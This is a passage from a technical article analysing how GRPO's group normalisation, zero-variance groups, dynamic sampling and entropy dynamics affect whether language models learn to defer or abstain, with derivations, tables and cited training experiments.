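Training pushes the model away from deferring in proportion to its success rate on the task, so an impossible task creates no such push. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward doesn't teach the model to defer, but it doesn't directly make deferral rarer either. If a model trained on binary rewards stops deferring on impossible tasks, the cause must be elsewhere, most likely in its training on tasks it can do, which changes the weights that all prompts share.

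The ternary reward strongly favours asking on the impossible task, but only in the few groups where at least one rollout asks a question. The developer can therefore choose the right reward and still see almost no effect on the tasks that motivated it.

A model that defers in all eight rollouts also gets no gradient, even on a prompt it could have solved, because every rollout earns the same reward.

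### A lone different reward always counts the same

The +2.65 in the table is the same figure that an earlier example gave for penalties of both 1 and 9. It equals √7, and the general rule takes a few lines to derive. Suppose one rollout earns a and the other G − 1 earn b. The mean is b + (a − b)/G, so the lone rollout lies above or below it by

(a − b)(G − 1)/G

The variance is the average of the squared distances from the mean, which works out at (a − b)²(G − 1)/G². Its square root is |a − b| × √(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other cancels both the G and the size of the gap:

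A = +√(G − 1) if a > b, and −√(G − 1) if a < b

Each of the other rollouts gets an advantage of 1/√(G − 1) with the opposite sign. For a lone rollout the figure is 2.65 in a group of eight, 3.87 in a group of sixteen and 7.94 in a group of 64. (Implementations that compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G get slightly smaller values, such as 2.47 for a group of eight, but the gap still cancels.)

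A developer might give a question a reward of −0.9 and a wrong deletion −1, to indicate that asking is barely better than losing the accounts. In a group with one question and seven wrong deletions, the question gets an advantage of +2.65, while a question worth +0.9 among seven right deletions worth +1 gets −2.65.

Lucky guesses benefit in the same way. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) derive that, for any split of a binary reward, each correct rollout gets an advantage of √(wrong/correct). They point out that a lone correct answer in a group of sixteen gets 3.87 whether the model reasoned its way to it or picked it at random from four options. If one of the backup agent's eight rollouts deletes the right folder by chance, one asks, and six delete the wrong folder, the guess gets +2.33 and the question +0.90 under the ternary reward, compared with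 +2.65 and −0.38 under the binary reward.

The division can even reverse the sign of the average push on a rare deferral. Suppose a right deletion earns 1, a wrong one costs 4.5 and asking earns 0. By the break-even rule, asking is better whenever a deletion has less than an 82% chance of being right. Now take an agent that is right 80% of the time and a group with one question and seven deletions:

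- With a probability of 21%, all seven deletions are right, and the question gets −2.65.
- With a probability of 37%, exactly one is wrong, and the question gets −0.10.
- With a probability of 28%, exactly two are wrong, and the question gets +0.21.

Averaged over these and the rarer outcomes, the question's advantage is −0.46, so training makes questions rarer even though they earn more reward than deletions. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the average would be +0.09. A mistake with a large penalty raises that standard deviation, so the division shrinks the question's advantage in the groups where asking turned out better than deleting. In this example, the division lowers the break-even point for rare questions from 82% to about 71%.

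### When answers become the rare outcome

Che and colleagues study the opposite situation, in which the model already abstains nearly every time and answers are rare. They use the reward described earlier, in which a wrong answer costs λ points and the break-even chance of being right is λ/(1 + λ). If the model answers with a probability well below 1/G, a group almost never contains more than one answer. By the square-root result, that answer gets +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. With q now standing for the chance that an answer is right, its average advantage is

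q√(G − 1) − (1 − q)√(G − 1) = (2q − 1)√(G − 1)

The penalty no longer appears in the formula, and the sign changes at q = 1/2, so the algorithm behaves as if the developer had set λ to 1.

If λ = 4.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65 on average, so the model should abstain. But in a group of eight where only one rollout answers, that answer has an average advantage of 0.4 × 2.65 = +1.06, so training makes answers more likely. The same happens on every prompt where the model has between a 50% and an 82% chance of being right.

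This doesn't continue until the model answers everything in that range. Once several answers appear in each group, the standard deviation no longer cancels the penalty completely, and the average push turns negative again. Che and colleagues show that the two pushes balance at an answer rate of the order of 1/G. If every prompt had its own logit, training would end with three levels:

| Chance of being right (λ = 4.5) | What the rule prescribes | Where GRPO settles |
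|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Abstain | Abstains |
| 50% to 82% | Abstain | Answers at a rate of about 1/G |
| Above 82% | Answer | Answers |

In the middle range, the answer rate depends on the group size rather than the penalty. The damage is limited because the model still abstains most of the time, and it would abstain throughout this range if it always output its most likely option. But raising the penalty to eliminate the remaining wrong answers would have little effect.

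Above the 1/G level, the penalty does set the direction of the push, but normalisation also removes much of the effect of making it harsher. For questions with a 30% chance of a right answer, raising λ from 1 to 50 makes the push towards abstaining about 87 times stronger without normalisation. With normalisation, in groups of 256 and at an answer rate of 5%, the push becomes only about twice as strong.

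Che and colleagues obtained these results by enumerating every possible group, then tested the results by training a four-parameter decision rule on a real model's frozen internal signal. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 shifted the crossover by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted factor of about 4. Below the crossover, changing λ among 1, 4 and 9 did not change the push.

For a model that rarely defers at first, this problem arises later in training, if a ternary reward leads the model to abstain on almost every prompt. At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, and when an answer does appear, the update doesn't depend on the size of the penalty for a mistake.

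### Estimators that drop the standard deviation

An obvious remedy is to subtract the mean and stop there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, propose this under the name Dr. GRPO. An older method, REINFORCE leave-one-out or RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and leaves out the one it is scoring. The two are nearly the same. If b is the average of the others, the group's mean is (Rᵢ + (G − 1)b)/G, so

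Rᵢ − mean = (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − b)

The constant (G − 1)/G acts like a small change in the learning rate. The table shows the advantage of the single question in several groups of eight.

| Group and reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, binary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 wrong, ternary | +2.65 | +0.88 | +1.00 |
| 7 wrong, ternary with a penalty of 9 | +2.65 | +7.88 | +9.00 |
| 5 wrong, 2 right, binary | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
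| 5 wrong, 2 right, ternary | +0.44 | +0.38 | +0.43 |

Dropping the division restores the size of the penalty, and therefore the break-even point the developer intended. Che and colleagues show that, for these estimators, the average push on answering is the ordinary policy gradient times (G − 1)/G, so it has the right sign at every answer rate. But like the ordinary policy gradient, it shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rare action. A zero-variance group still contributes nothing, because equal rewards minus their mean are zero.

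The division has one benefit for rare deferrals. On the impossible task with the ordinary ternary reward, it triples the advantage of a lone question, from 0.88 to 2.65. Bay and Yearick saw a comparable effect on rare successes when they simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit and a realistic starting difficulty. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Extra weight on rare outcomes helps if those outcomes deserve it, as correct solutions do. Whether a deferral deserves it depends on whether the rest of its group fairly represents the alternatives.

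Evidence from language models is mixed and covers only correct answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, and found that dividing by the standard deviation generally lowered final performance.

Dr. GRPO also removes the original GRPO objective's division of each rollout's contribution by its length, which may matter most for deferrals because they are usually short. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that this division gives short correct outputs larger updates per token than long ones, and long wrong outputs smaller penalties per token than short ones. Suppose a question of 20 tokens and a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token of the question then gets a weight of −0.029, and each token of the failed attempt −0.00029.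 Under a binary reward, the length division therefore penalises the tokens of a short deferral most heavily. If a ternary reward favours asking, the same division reinforces each token of the question more strongly.

### Larger groups

A larger group is more likely to contain a deferral. On an impossible task with a ternary reward, deferral takes the place of success in the formulas above. A group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of containing a deferral at a deferral rate of 1%, and about 2,300 at Granite's rate of 0.03%. Aphale and Liu note that the success rate at which half of all groups have zero variance falls only in proportion to 1/G, so doubling the number of rollouts halves that rate.

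At a deferral rate of 1%, a batch of 512 rollouts contains about five deferrals, whether the developer splits it into 64 groups of eight or eight groups of 64. The group size only changes which rollouts each deferral is compared with. With RLOO, this affects the noise in the update but not its average. With GRPO, a deferral that is the only success in its group gets an advantage of 7.94 in a group of 64, compared with 2.65 in a group of eight, so the same five deferrals move the model further. This works like a higher learning rate for rare outcomes, including lucky guesses.

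Larger groups also narrow the range of answer rates where the error penalty vanishes, since that range lies below about 1/G. However, each batch then covers fewer prompts.

Bay and Yearick stress that no group size helps when the reward is binary and the success rate is exactly zero, because every extra rollout earns another −1. In practice, more rollouts don't always help even when some succeed. In the Countdown experiments, keeping groups of 16 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of eight for a 3-billion-parameter model stabilised the start of training, but these models finished well below those trained with groups of four throughout.

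### Discarding zero-variance groups and sampling again

Zero-variance groups also dilute the batch. If 90 of 100 groups contribute nothing, the average gradient is a tenth of what the other ten would give. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, deal with this through dynamic sampling. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It samples a group of G rollouts for each prompt in a batch.
2. It discards every group in which all the answers are correct or none are.
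3. It draws more prompts and repeats until the batch is full.
4. It updates the model on the groups that remain.

The paper's experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with groups of 16 rollouts. Dynamic sampling was added last, after several other changes such as a wider clipping range, and raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42 to 50.

This looks like a remedy for rare deferrals, because every group in the batch now carries a signal. Che and colleagues prove that it gains nothing per rollout. Let M be the probability that a group's rewards differ. Since the other groups have a gradient of zero,

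average gradient of all groups = M × average gradient of the groups that differ

Keeping only the groups whose rollouts earn different rewards makes each step larger by a factor of 1/M, but the algorithm must sample 1/M times as many groups to fill the batch. The two factors cancel exactly, so the step size per sampled group is unchanged for every group size, reward and mixture of prompts.

On the impossible backup task with a ternary reward, an agent that asks 1% of the time produces a usable group 7.7% of the time. Filling a batch with 100 usable groups takes about 1,300 groups, or 10,400 rollouts, instead of the 800 rollouts in an unfiltered batch. The average step is 13 times as large but takes 13 times as many rollouts, so learning would be faster per training step but not per rollout. In Che and colleagues' calculations, the filtered and unfiltered learning curves agreed to six significant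 figures when plotted against rollouts.

The proof covers the average effect of the reward in a learner that moves in proportion to the gradient. Adam rescales its steps, so a real run can depart from the proof. The KL penalty's effect also differs between the two methods, because the penalty acts once per step and training with the filter takes fewer steps per rollout. In groups of eight with an answer rate of 0.1%, the filter makes the penalty 125 times weaker per rollout. DAPO has no KL penalty. Che and colleagues also planned to compare the two methods on signals from a real model, but so many groups had equal rewards that dynamic sampling used up its sampling budget at the first step. Any developer who caps the number of extra samples faces the same limit when deferrals are very rare.

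The theorem doesn't rule out practical gains from dynamic sampling. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra samples needn't slow training much, since a few very long outputs take up most of the generation time. Steadier gradients may also help. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, however, dynamic sampling learned fastest per step but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO for LLM Reasoning Enhancement* (2025) tested it with groups of eight and found that it increased sampling without improving accuracy.

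*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, the filter discards hard prompts and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. By Che and colleagues' identity, plain GRPO already has this bias, because the discarded groups contributed no gradient. The paper instead adapts the number of rollouts to the prompt, which helps if the model can sometimes succeed on a hard prompt. On an impossible task with a binary reward, extra rollouts would only produce more failures.

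DAPO's filter keeps a group if the number of correct answers lies strictly between zero and G. With a binary reward, this is the same as requiring the rewards to differ, but with a ternary reward, a group can have different rewards and no correct answers. For example, the filter discards a group with seven wrong deletions and one question, even though the question has an advantage of +2.65. A developer who added a ternary reward but left the filter unchanged would remove every group from the impossible tasks, including the few that could have taught the agent to ask. Testing for a nonzero standard deviation in the rewards instead of counting correct answers would avoid this.

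Screening the data before training can have the same effect. Aphale and Liu sampled 16 solutions to each programming problem and kept only the problems that their model solved between one and 14 times. This is sensible for a study of correct answers, because it removes prompts that would mostly produce zero-variance groups. If the aim were to teach deferral, this screening would also remove the problems where the model most needed to defer.

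He, Sun and colleagues instead make zero-variance groups produce a gradient. When too many groups have zero variance, their method includes invented rewards in the mean and standard deviation. If every rollout in a group earned zero, the invented rewards are positive numbers of at most 0.1, so every real reward falls below the mean. With eight real and eight invented rewards, each real rollout gets an advantage of about −0.81. The method raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by four to six percentage points.

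Under a binary reward, a question in such a group gets −0.81, the same as the failures around it. On an impossible task this does no lasting harm on average, because a group with a question lowers the asking logit, each group without one raises it slightly, and the two effects cancel. On a task the agent can sometimes do, questions are more common in groups without a success than in rollouts generally, so the effects don't quite cancel and the invented rewards add a small push against asking. These rewards push the model away from whatever it tried, but they carry no information about whether a question would have been better than a wrong deletion.

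## Training logs: how often groups carry no signal and how entropy falls

The formula for zero-variance groups uses the success rate, which varies widely between prompts in a real training set. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems on average. If it had a 60% chance on every problem, only 1.7% of groups of eight would earn equal rewards, but if it always solved 60% of the problems and never solved the rest, every group would. Training logs show where real runs fall between these extremes.

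### Measured shares of zero-variance groups

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 16,882 training steps, 9,922 had zero reward variance, and the model generated over 46 million tokens during those 9,922 steps. With eight rollouts per step, that is about 580 tokens per rollout, a plausible length for a worked solution, so each logged step seems to contain a single group.

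Three other papers logged related quantities. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counted the mathematics problems on which all 16 rollouts failed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to call software tools. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps. Aphale and Liu calculated the last row of the table for a programming model.

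| Source | Model and task | Group size | Share without a signal | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Li and colleagues | Mathematics (MATH) | 8 | 58.77% of groups | 53.6% early, 61.0% middle, 61.8% late |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 16 | 33.6% of problems, all-failed only | Average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 16 | 24.4% of problems, all-failed only | Average |
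| Liu, Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, tool calls | – | About 80% of prompts | Much of training |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, phone apps | – | 14%, then 48% of rollouts | Start, then later |
| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 8 | 19%, then 85% of groups (calculated) | Start, then step 200 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues counted rollouts with an advantage within 0.01 of zero, which can include a few from groups whose rewards differ. The tool-calling figure is high even though the developers had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model.

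Of these models, only the phone agent had a deferral option that could earn reward. The logs therefore show how often the reward gave no training signal on a prompt, which is one condition under which a rare deferral would go unlearned, but they can't show that a model stopped asking questions.

### All-failed and all-correct groups

All-failed groups matter most for deferral, but a combined figure such as the 58.77% counts them together with all-correct ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, explains that under a binary reward, easy prompts become all-correct as the model improves while hard ones stay all-failed, so fewer prompts can still teach the model anything. It advises developers to log the share of zero-variance groups from the first step.

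A prompt with an all-correct group in one pass through the data tends to have one in the next. In the tool-calling runs, the chance of this was above 80% for most of training. With conversations of several turns, it was above 90%.

Zhang and colleagues compared two variants of GRPO at successive checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-failed problems and the test score, measured relative to the better variant. But a model that can solve fewer problems will have more all-failed groups and a lower score even if those groups don't harm training. The paper's own method, which samples extra rollouts for all-failed problems until one succeeds, gives a better indication of their effect. It cut the all-failed share from 33.6% to 26.1% for the smaller model and from 24.4% to 17.8% for the larger, but average accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 34.5% and from 46.9% to 48.0%.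 The method also discards many rollouts to save computation, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives little reason to think that all-failed groups were what limited the models' accuracy.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked individual prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. Prompts that the model was slow to learn contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. However, 35 of the 156 prompts in this analysis contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so a lack of reward variance can't explain their slow improvement. The researchers didn't store the responses, so they couldn't check whether the rollouts lacked some useful kind of content. Without stored responses, nobody could search such a log for rare questions or abstentions either.

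Even when the rewards in a group differ, they only roughly indicate which parts of a rollout were good. Yu, Li and colleagues had a language model judge the steps in answers to 500 MATH problems without seeing whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in the wrong answers to be correct, and GRPO penalised those steps along with the mistakes. If the backup agent notices the second folder and then deletes the wrong one, training makes it less likely to notice the folder next time.

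### How too much supervised training leads to all-failed groups

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned copies of the same programming model on written solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each copy with GRPO. Before GRPO, the longest-trained copy performed best, solving 18.7% of test problems per attempt. After 200 steps of GRPO, one run that started from this copy had fallen to 2.0%. At that rate, the formula gives zero variance in 85% of groups, almost always because every attempt in the group failed.

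Nobody counted those groups, and the 2.0% comes from a small set of test problems. Because problems vary in difficulty, a training set with the same average success rate would have a higher share of such groups than the formula gives.

The copy trained for one pass started lower, at 15.1%, but did much better under GRPO. At its best it solved 81% of problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 48% for the longest-trained copy. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to supervised training that had made the model's outputs too similar. A supervised warm start for deferral carries the same risk, since too much training on examples of asking could make the model give the same response in all eight rollouts.

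### Groups in which every rollout defers

A zero-variance group can also consist entirely of correct deferrals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to refuse harmful requests while helping with benign ones. The model showed no learning with 30 training prompts, each used about 80 times, but it did learn with 1,000. The proposed explanation is that the model, given safety instructions in its prompt, already produced eight good refusals to a harmful request, all with full reward. The paper didn't report how many groups were like this, so the larger set may have helped for other reasons.

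The phone agent could also hold back by pressing the back button or ending the task. Hu and colleagues tested this on altered screens and instructions, where the original action no longer made sense. Supervised fine-tuning raised the agent's success on these cases from 13.9% to 71.2%, and standard GRPO then raised it to between 76.8% and 78.3%, depending on the reward. In their log of standard GRPO, the share of near-zero advantages more than tripled. Deferral can therefore improve even as a growing share of advantages provides almost no training signal.

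In zero-variance groups, the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference model. The phone agent's reference model had already learned from supervised examples to hold back, so the penalty helped to preserve that behaviour. If the reference model asks in only 1% of rollouts, the penalty pulls the policy towards that rate.

### Why entropy falls

Entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are, so it might seem to show whether rare actions are disappearing. Whether it falls depends on which options gain. Suppose each option a has its own logit and an update changes that logit by Δθ(a). For a small update, the softmax changes the option's probability by

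Δπ(a) = π(a) × (Δθ(a) − average Δθ)

where the average weights each option by its probability. Substituting this into the entropy H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) gives

ΔH = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) × (Δθ(a) − average Δθ) = −Cov(ln π, Δθ)

Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong to options that were already likely, because the covariance between log-probability and logit change is then positive. In the policy gradient, the logit change Δθ(a) is the learning rate times π(a) times the advantage. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this relation in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* to explain entropy collapse as the result of a positive covariance between log-probability and advantage.

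Suppose the backup agent deletes 90% of the time and asks 10% of the time, and the better choice gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0.

| Option | Probability | ln π | Advantage if deleting is better | Advantage if asking is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.90 | −0.105 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask | 0.10 | −2.303 | −0.9 | +0.9 |

If deleting is better, the covariance between ln π and the advantage is

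0.90 × (−0.105) × 0.1 + 0.10 × (−2.303) × (−0.9) = +0.20

If asking is better, the covariance is −0.20. With the extra factor π(a) included, the agent's entropy starts at 0.325 and, per unit of learning rate, falls by 0.036 if asking is worse and rises by 0.036 if asking is better. Learning a rare deferral should therefore raise the entropy of the decision at first. But if the agent initially asks 1% of the time instead of 10%, the rise is only 0.0009, about a fortieth as much, and would be hard to see in a log.

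Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell towards zero throughout. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, it was down 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The researchers fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for each fit. Performance then reaches a ceiling of b − a when the entropy runs out. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) later derived an approximation of the same form, but only for a particular schedule of learning rates and a target policy that always earns the full reward.

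The curve does not hold in general, because models can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without a term that kept entropy near its starting level. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with the term and 45.0% without it, although the final entropies were 0.31 and 0.018 respectively. The correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied by task, from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

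### Which tokens lower the entropy

Jin and colleagues also trained the model on only some of its tokens. The final entropy was 0.015 when they left out tokens with negative advantages and 0.88 when they left out tokens with positive advantages. Most of the tokens the model samples are already likely, so rewarding sampled tokens mostly makes likely tokens likelier. Splitting each batch of rollouts into four parts and updating the model after each part, instead of once per batch, also lowered the final entropy, from 0.118 to 0.018.

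In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) excluded from training any token in a correct answer to which the model already gave a probability of at least 99%. Entropy then rose in all three Qwen3 models they tested, whereas it fell when they trained on every token. Much of the fall therefore comes from reinforcing text that the model was already almost certain to write.

Penalising likely outputs raises entropy but does little to make a rarely sampled question more likely. Suppose the agent uses one delete command 60% of the time and another 39% of the time, and asks a question 1% of the time. If the first command gets an advantage of −1, the update raises the logit of the second command by 0.39 per unit of learning rate and the logit for asking by only 0.01, so most of the lost probability goes to the second delete command.

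In agent training, failed rollouts can make even correct ones less likely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that this happens when the rollouts in a group have similar gradients and those of the failed rollouts are sufficiently larger. The update then lowers the probability of every sampled rollout, and the lost probability goes to outputs outside the group. These could include questions, but the update doesn't favour questions over nonsense.

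More entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety, either. Aphale and Liu tried to restore it in their overtrained model with label smoothing, a form of supervised training that spreads some probability evenly over the vocabulary. After GRPO, the smoothed model solved at most 21% of the problems in ten attempts, compared with 53% for the unsmoothed one.

### Token entropy and the choice to defer

The entropy of an agent's output is the entropy of its decision plus the average entropy of the wording once it has decided. Suppose the agent asks 1% of the time and deletes 99% of the time, which gives the decision an entropy of 0.056 nats. If each response is 20 tokens long and each token has an average entropy of 0.3 nats, the wording contributes 6 nats. If the agent stops asking, the total falls from 6.056 to 6.000, which is less than 1%. With 500 tokens of reasoning before the decision, the fall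 would be about 0.04%. A small change in how varied the wording is could therefore hide the loss of asking.

Measurements from real runs suggest that averages do hide decisions in this way. When Liu, Qian and colleagues logged reasoning and tool calls separately, the reasoning tokens had much higher entropy throughout training. An average over the whole response therefore mainly reflects the reasoning, and the tool call that deletes a folder has little effect on it. The average also gives every token equal weight, although Yu, Li and colleagues found that some tokens matter far more than others. They took 2,460 problems that a trained model had solved and randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones.

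Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is more directly relevant to deferral than entropy. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both sets of probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, and the runs with more severe entropy collapse were more overconfident. A model that uses its confidence to decide when to ask will then have more trouble telling which requests need a question.

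### Template collapse

Entropy can also look healthy while the model ignores what the user wrote. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They studied agents that reason before each action, and split the entropy of the reasoning Z across all inputs X into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The first part, I(X; Z), is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The second, H(Z | X), measures how much the reasoning varies for a single input, and is what entropy logs usually track. If the agent produces many different passages but draws them from the same distribution whatever the input, H(Z | X) is high and I(X; Z) is zero.

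To detect this, the researchers took the reasoning from a batch of prompts and calculated how likely the model was to write each passage under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, each passage should be most likely under its own prompt. With 64 prompts and complete template collapse, the most likely prompt is the right one only 1.56% of the time, the same as random guessing.

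A measure of mutual information had a moderate rank correlation with final task performance (+0.39), while the entropy measures had weak ones (between −0.11 and −0.14). Neither kind of measure predicts performance well, but higher entropy, if anything, went with slightly worse performance.

The proposed cause of template collapse is little or no reward variation within groups. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal sets by how much the rewards varied within each group. The reward gradient was larger in sets with higher variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus was about the same in every set. These two terms therefore have more influence on the update when rewards vary little, and neither depends on what the prompt requires. Over many updates, they can make the reasoning less specific to the input while the entropy bonus keeps it varied.

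The experiments measured reasoning, but the same split applies to decisions to defer. Suppose 10% of requests to the backup agent are ambiguous. One agent asks about exactly those requests, while a second asks with 10% probability on every request. Both ask equally often, so over all requests their decisions have the same entropy, 0.325 nats.

| | Asks exactly when the request is ambiguous | Asks at random |
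|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate, all requests | 10% | 10% |
| Decision entropy for a given request | 0 | 0.325 |
| Mutual information between request and decision | 0.325 | 0 |
| Deferral rate, ambiguous requests | 100% | 10% |
| Deferral rate, clear requests | 0% | 10% |

The first agent looks collapsed and the second looks healthy when judged by entropy for a given request. The overall deferral rate doesn't separate them, but a developer can tell them apart by labelling some training prompts as ambiguous or clear and logging the deferral rate for each kind.

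## Controlled experiments: teaching models to say "I don't know"

"I don't know" is the easiest deferral action to study. A grader can recognise it by matching a phrase, and researchers can train a small model on thousands of questions within a day. They have varied the reward, the training questions and the starting model, and measured how often the trained model abstains.

### One model and two tasks

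Jha and colleagues came closest to a direct test of rare sampling, because they trained Granite-3.3-2B on one task where it sometimes abstained and another where it almost never did. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, and each run used about 8,000 training questions and lasted at most 500 steps. On both tasks, they prompted the model to answer only if it was certain and to write "I don't know" otherwise.

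On the multiple-choice medical questions, where Granite initially abstained 6.6% of the time, its abstention rate followed the reward. It also seems to have chosen sensibly which questions to answer. At r = 0 it answered about a fifth of them and got 71% of those right, compared with 47% when it could not abstain. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so the 71% is based on just 21 answers.

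Granite's abstention rate on the open-ended problems of MATH went from 0.03% to 0.0% at r = −0.25, and a rough count shows that the algorithm had few abstentions to learn from. If each of the 8,000 problems received eight rollouts, Granite made 64,000 attempts. At its starting rates, about 4,200 of these would be abstentions on the medical questions, but only about 19 on the mathematics problems. The run may have gone through the problems more than once, since the batch settings imply 512 rollouts per step on a single GPU. At that rate, 500 steps would make four passes and yield about 77 abstentions in 256,000 attempts on the mathematics problems.

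The final 0.0% shows that abstention stayed rare, but not that it fell. The starting rate of 0.03% is one in about 3,300, so it must come from far more than 100 outputs, whereas the trained model was tested on only 100 questions. A model that abstained 3% of the time would still have a 5% chance of never abstaining in 100 questions.

### Was rare sampling the cause?

Jha and colleagues blame insufficient exploration, and 19 abstentions in 64,000 attempts make that plausible. But the reward may not have favoured abstaining. At r = −0.25, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if the model has less than a 37.5% chance of being right. Granite's average accuracy was 46% before training and 66% after it, so answering was the better choice on a problem of average difficulty throughout the run.

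The few abstentions that Granite sampled may therefore have taught it to stop abstaining. In a group with one abstention and seven answers, the abstention scores above the group's average only if at most two of the answers are right. If each answer is right with a probability equal to Granite's accuracy, this happens 30% of the time at its starting accuracy of 46% and 5% of the time at its final accuracy of 66%. If the problems were of average difficulty, training would have reinforced about six of the 19 abstentions at the starting accuracy, or about one at the final accuracy, and discouraged the others.

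However, problems differ in difficulty, and the model could nearly always fail many of them without the average showing it. The trained model earned an average reward of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. If it had abstained on exactly the 34% of problems it got wrong, it would have earned 0.66 − 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.575. We can't tell from the published averages how much of that gain was achievable, because they don't show Granite's chance of solving each problem or whether it could recognise the ones it would fail.

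The warm-started run abstained on 39% of the problems, but it differed from the run without a warm start in its reward and accuracy as well as its starting abstention rate. Its harsher r of −0.5 makes the two runs hard to compare, though it can't explain the extra abstentions because it makes abstaining less attractive. The warm start produced abstentions but didn't improve the policy. The warm-started model's average reward was 0.35 − 0.26 − 0.5 × 0.39 = −0.105, well below the 0.32 that the other model, which never abstained, would earn under either value of r.

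Jha and colleagues also tried a warm start called R-Tuning, which replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" on questions the model got wrong beforehand. With the same reward (r = −0.25), the R-Tuning model abstained on 81% of the mathematics problems, while the model without a warm start never abstained on them.

Even in this comparison, the two models differed in competence. At r = −0.95, where abstaining almost never pays off, the R-Tuning model answered 95% of the problems and got only 27% of those right. At r = −0.25, a model that weak would earn −0.47 by answering everything and −0.25 by always abstaining. For the model without a warm start, answering everything was far better than always abstaining. The two models therefore had very different incentives to abstain, as well as very different abstention rates.

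On the medical questions, the random warm start made abstention more common but not more selective. With r = −0.25, the warm start raised abstention from 7% to 21%, but about half of the answers were right either way. At r = 0, the warm-started model got 48% of its answers right, while the model trained by reinforcement learning alone got 71% right. One would expect this, because the warm-start labels put "I don't know" on a random 30% of questions, whether or not the model knew the answer.

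A clean test would use the same reward, problems and number of rollouts in both runs, and start with models that are equally good at mathematics. A developer could fine-tune two copies of Granite on the same worked solutions, add abstentions to one copy's training data, and check that both solve the same share of problems when they have to answer. Sampling each test problem many times would identify those with a success rate below 37.5%. If the copy trained on more abstentions learned to abstain on those problems and earned a higher reward, while the other kept guessing, rare sampling of abstentions would be the likely cause. The developer would also need to track accuracy throughout training, since the two copies could still diverge, and use several runs per condition and far more than 100 test questions.

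### Binary and ternary rewards

When a model does sample abstentions, whether it keeps abstaining after training depends largely on the reward. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents. Before training, the model abstained on 7.7% of the test questions, close to Granite's starting rate on the medical questions. One run used a binary reward and another a ternary reward, and a larger language model graded the answers. Two other copies of the model had supervised training only.

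| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised training on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Supervised training with R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
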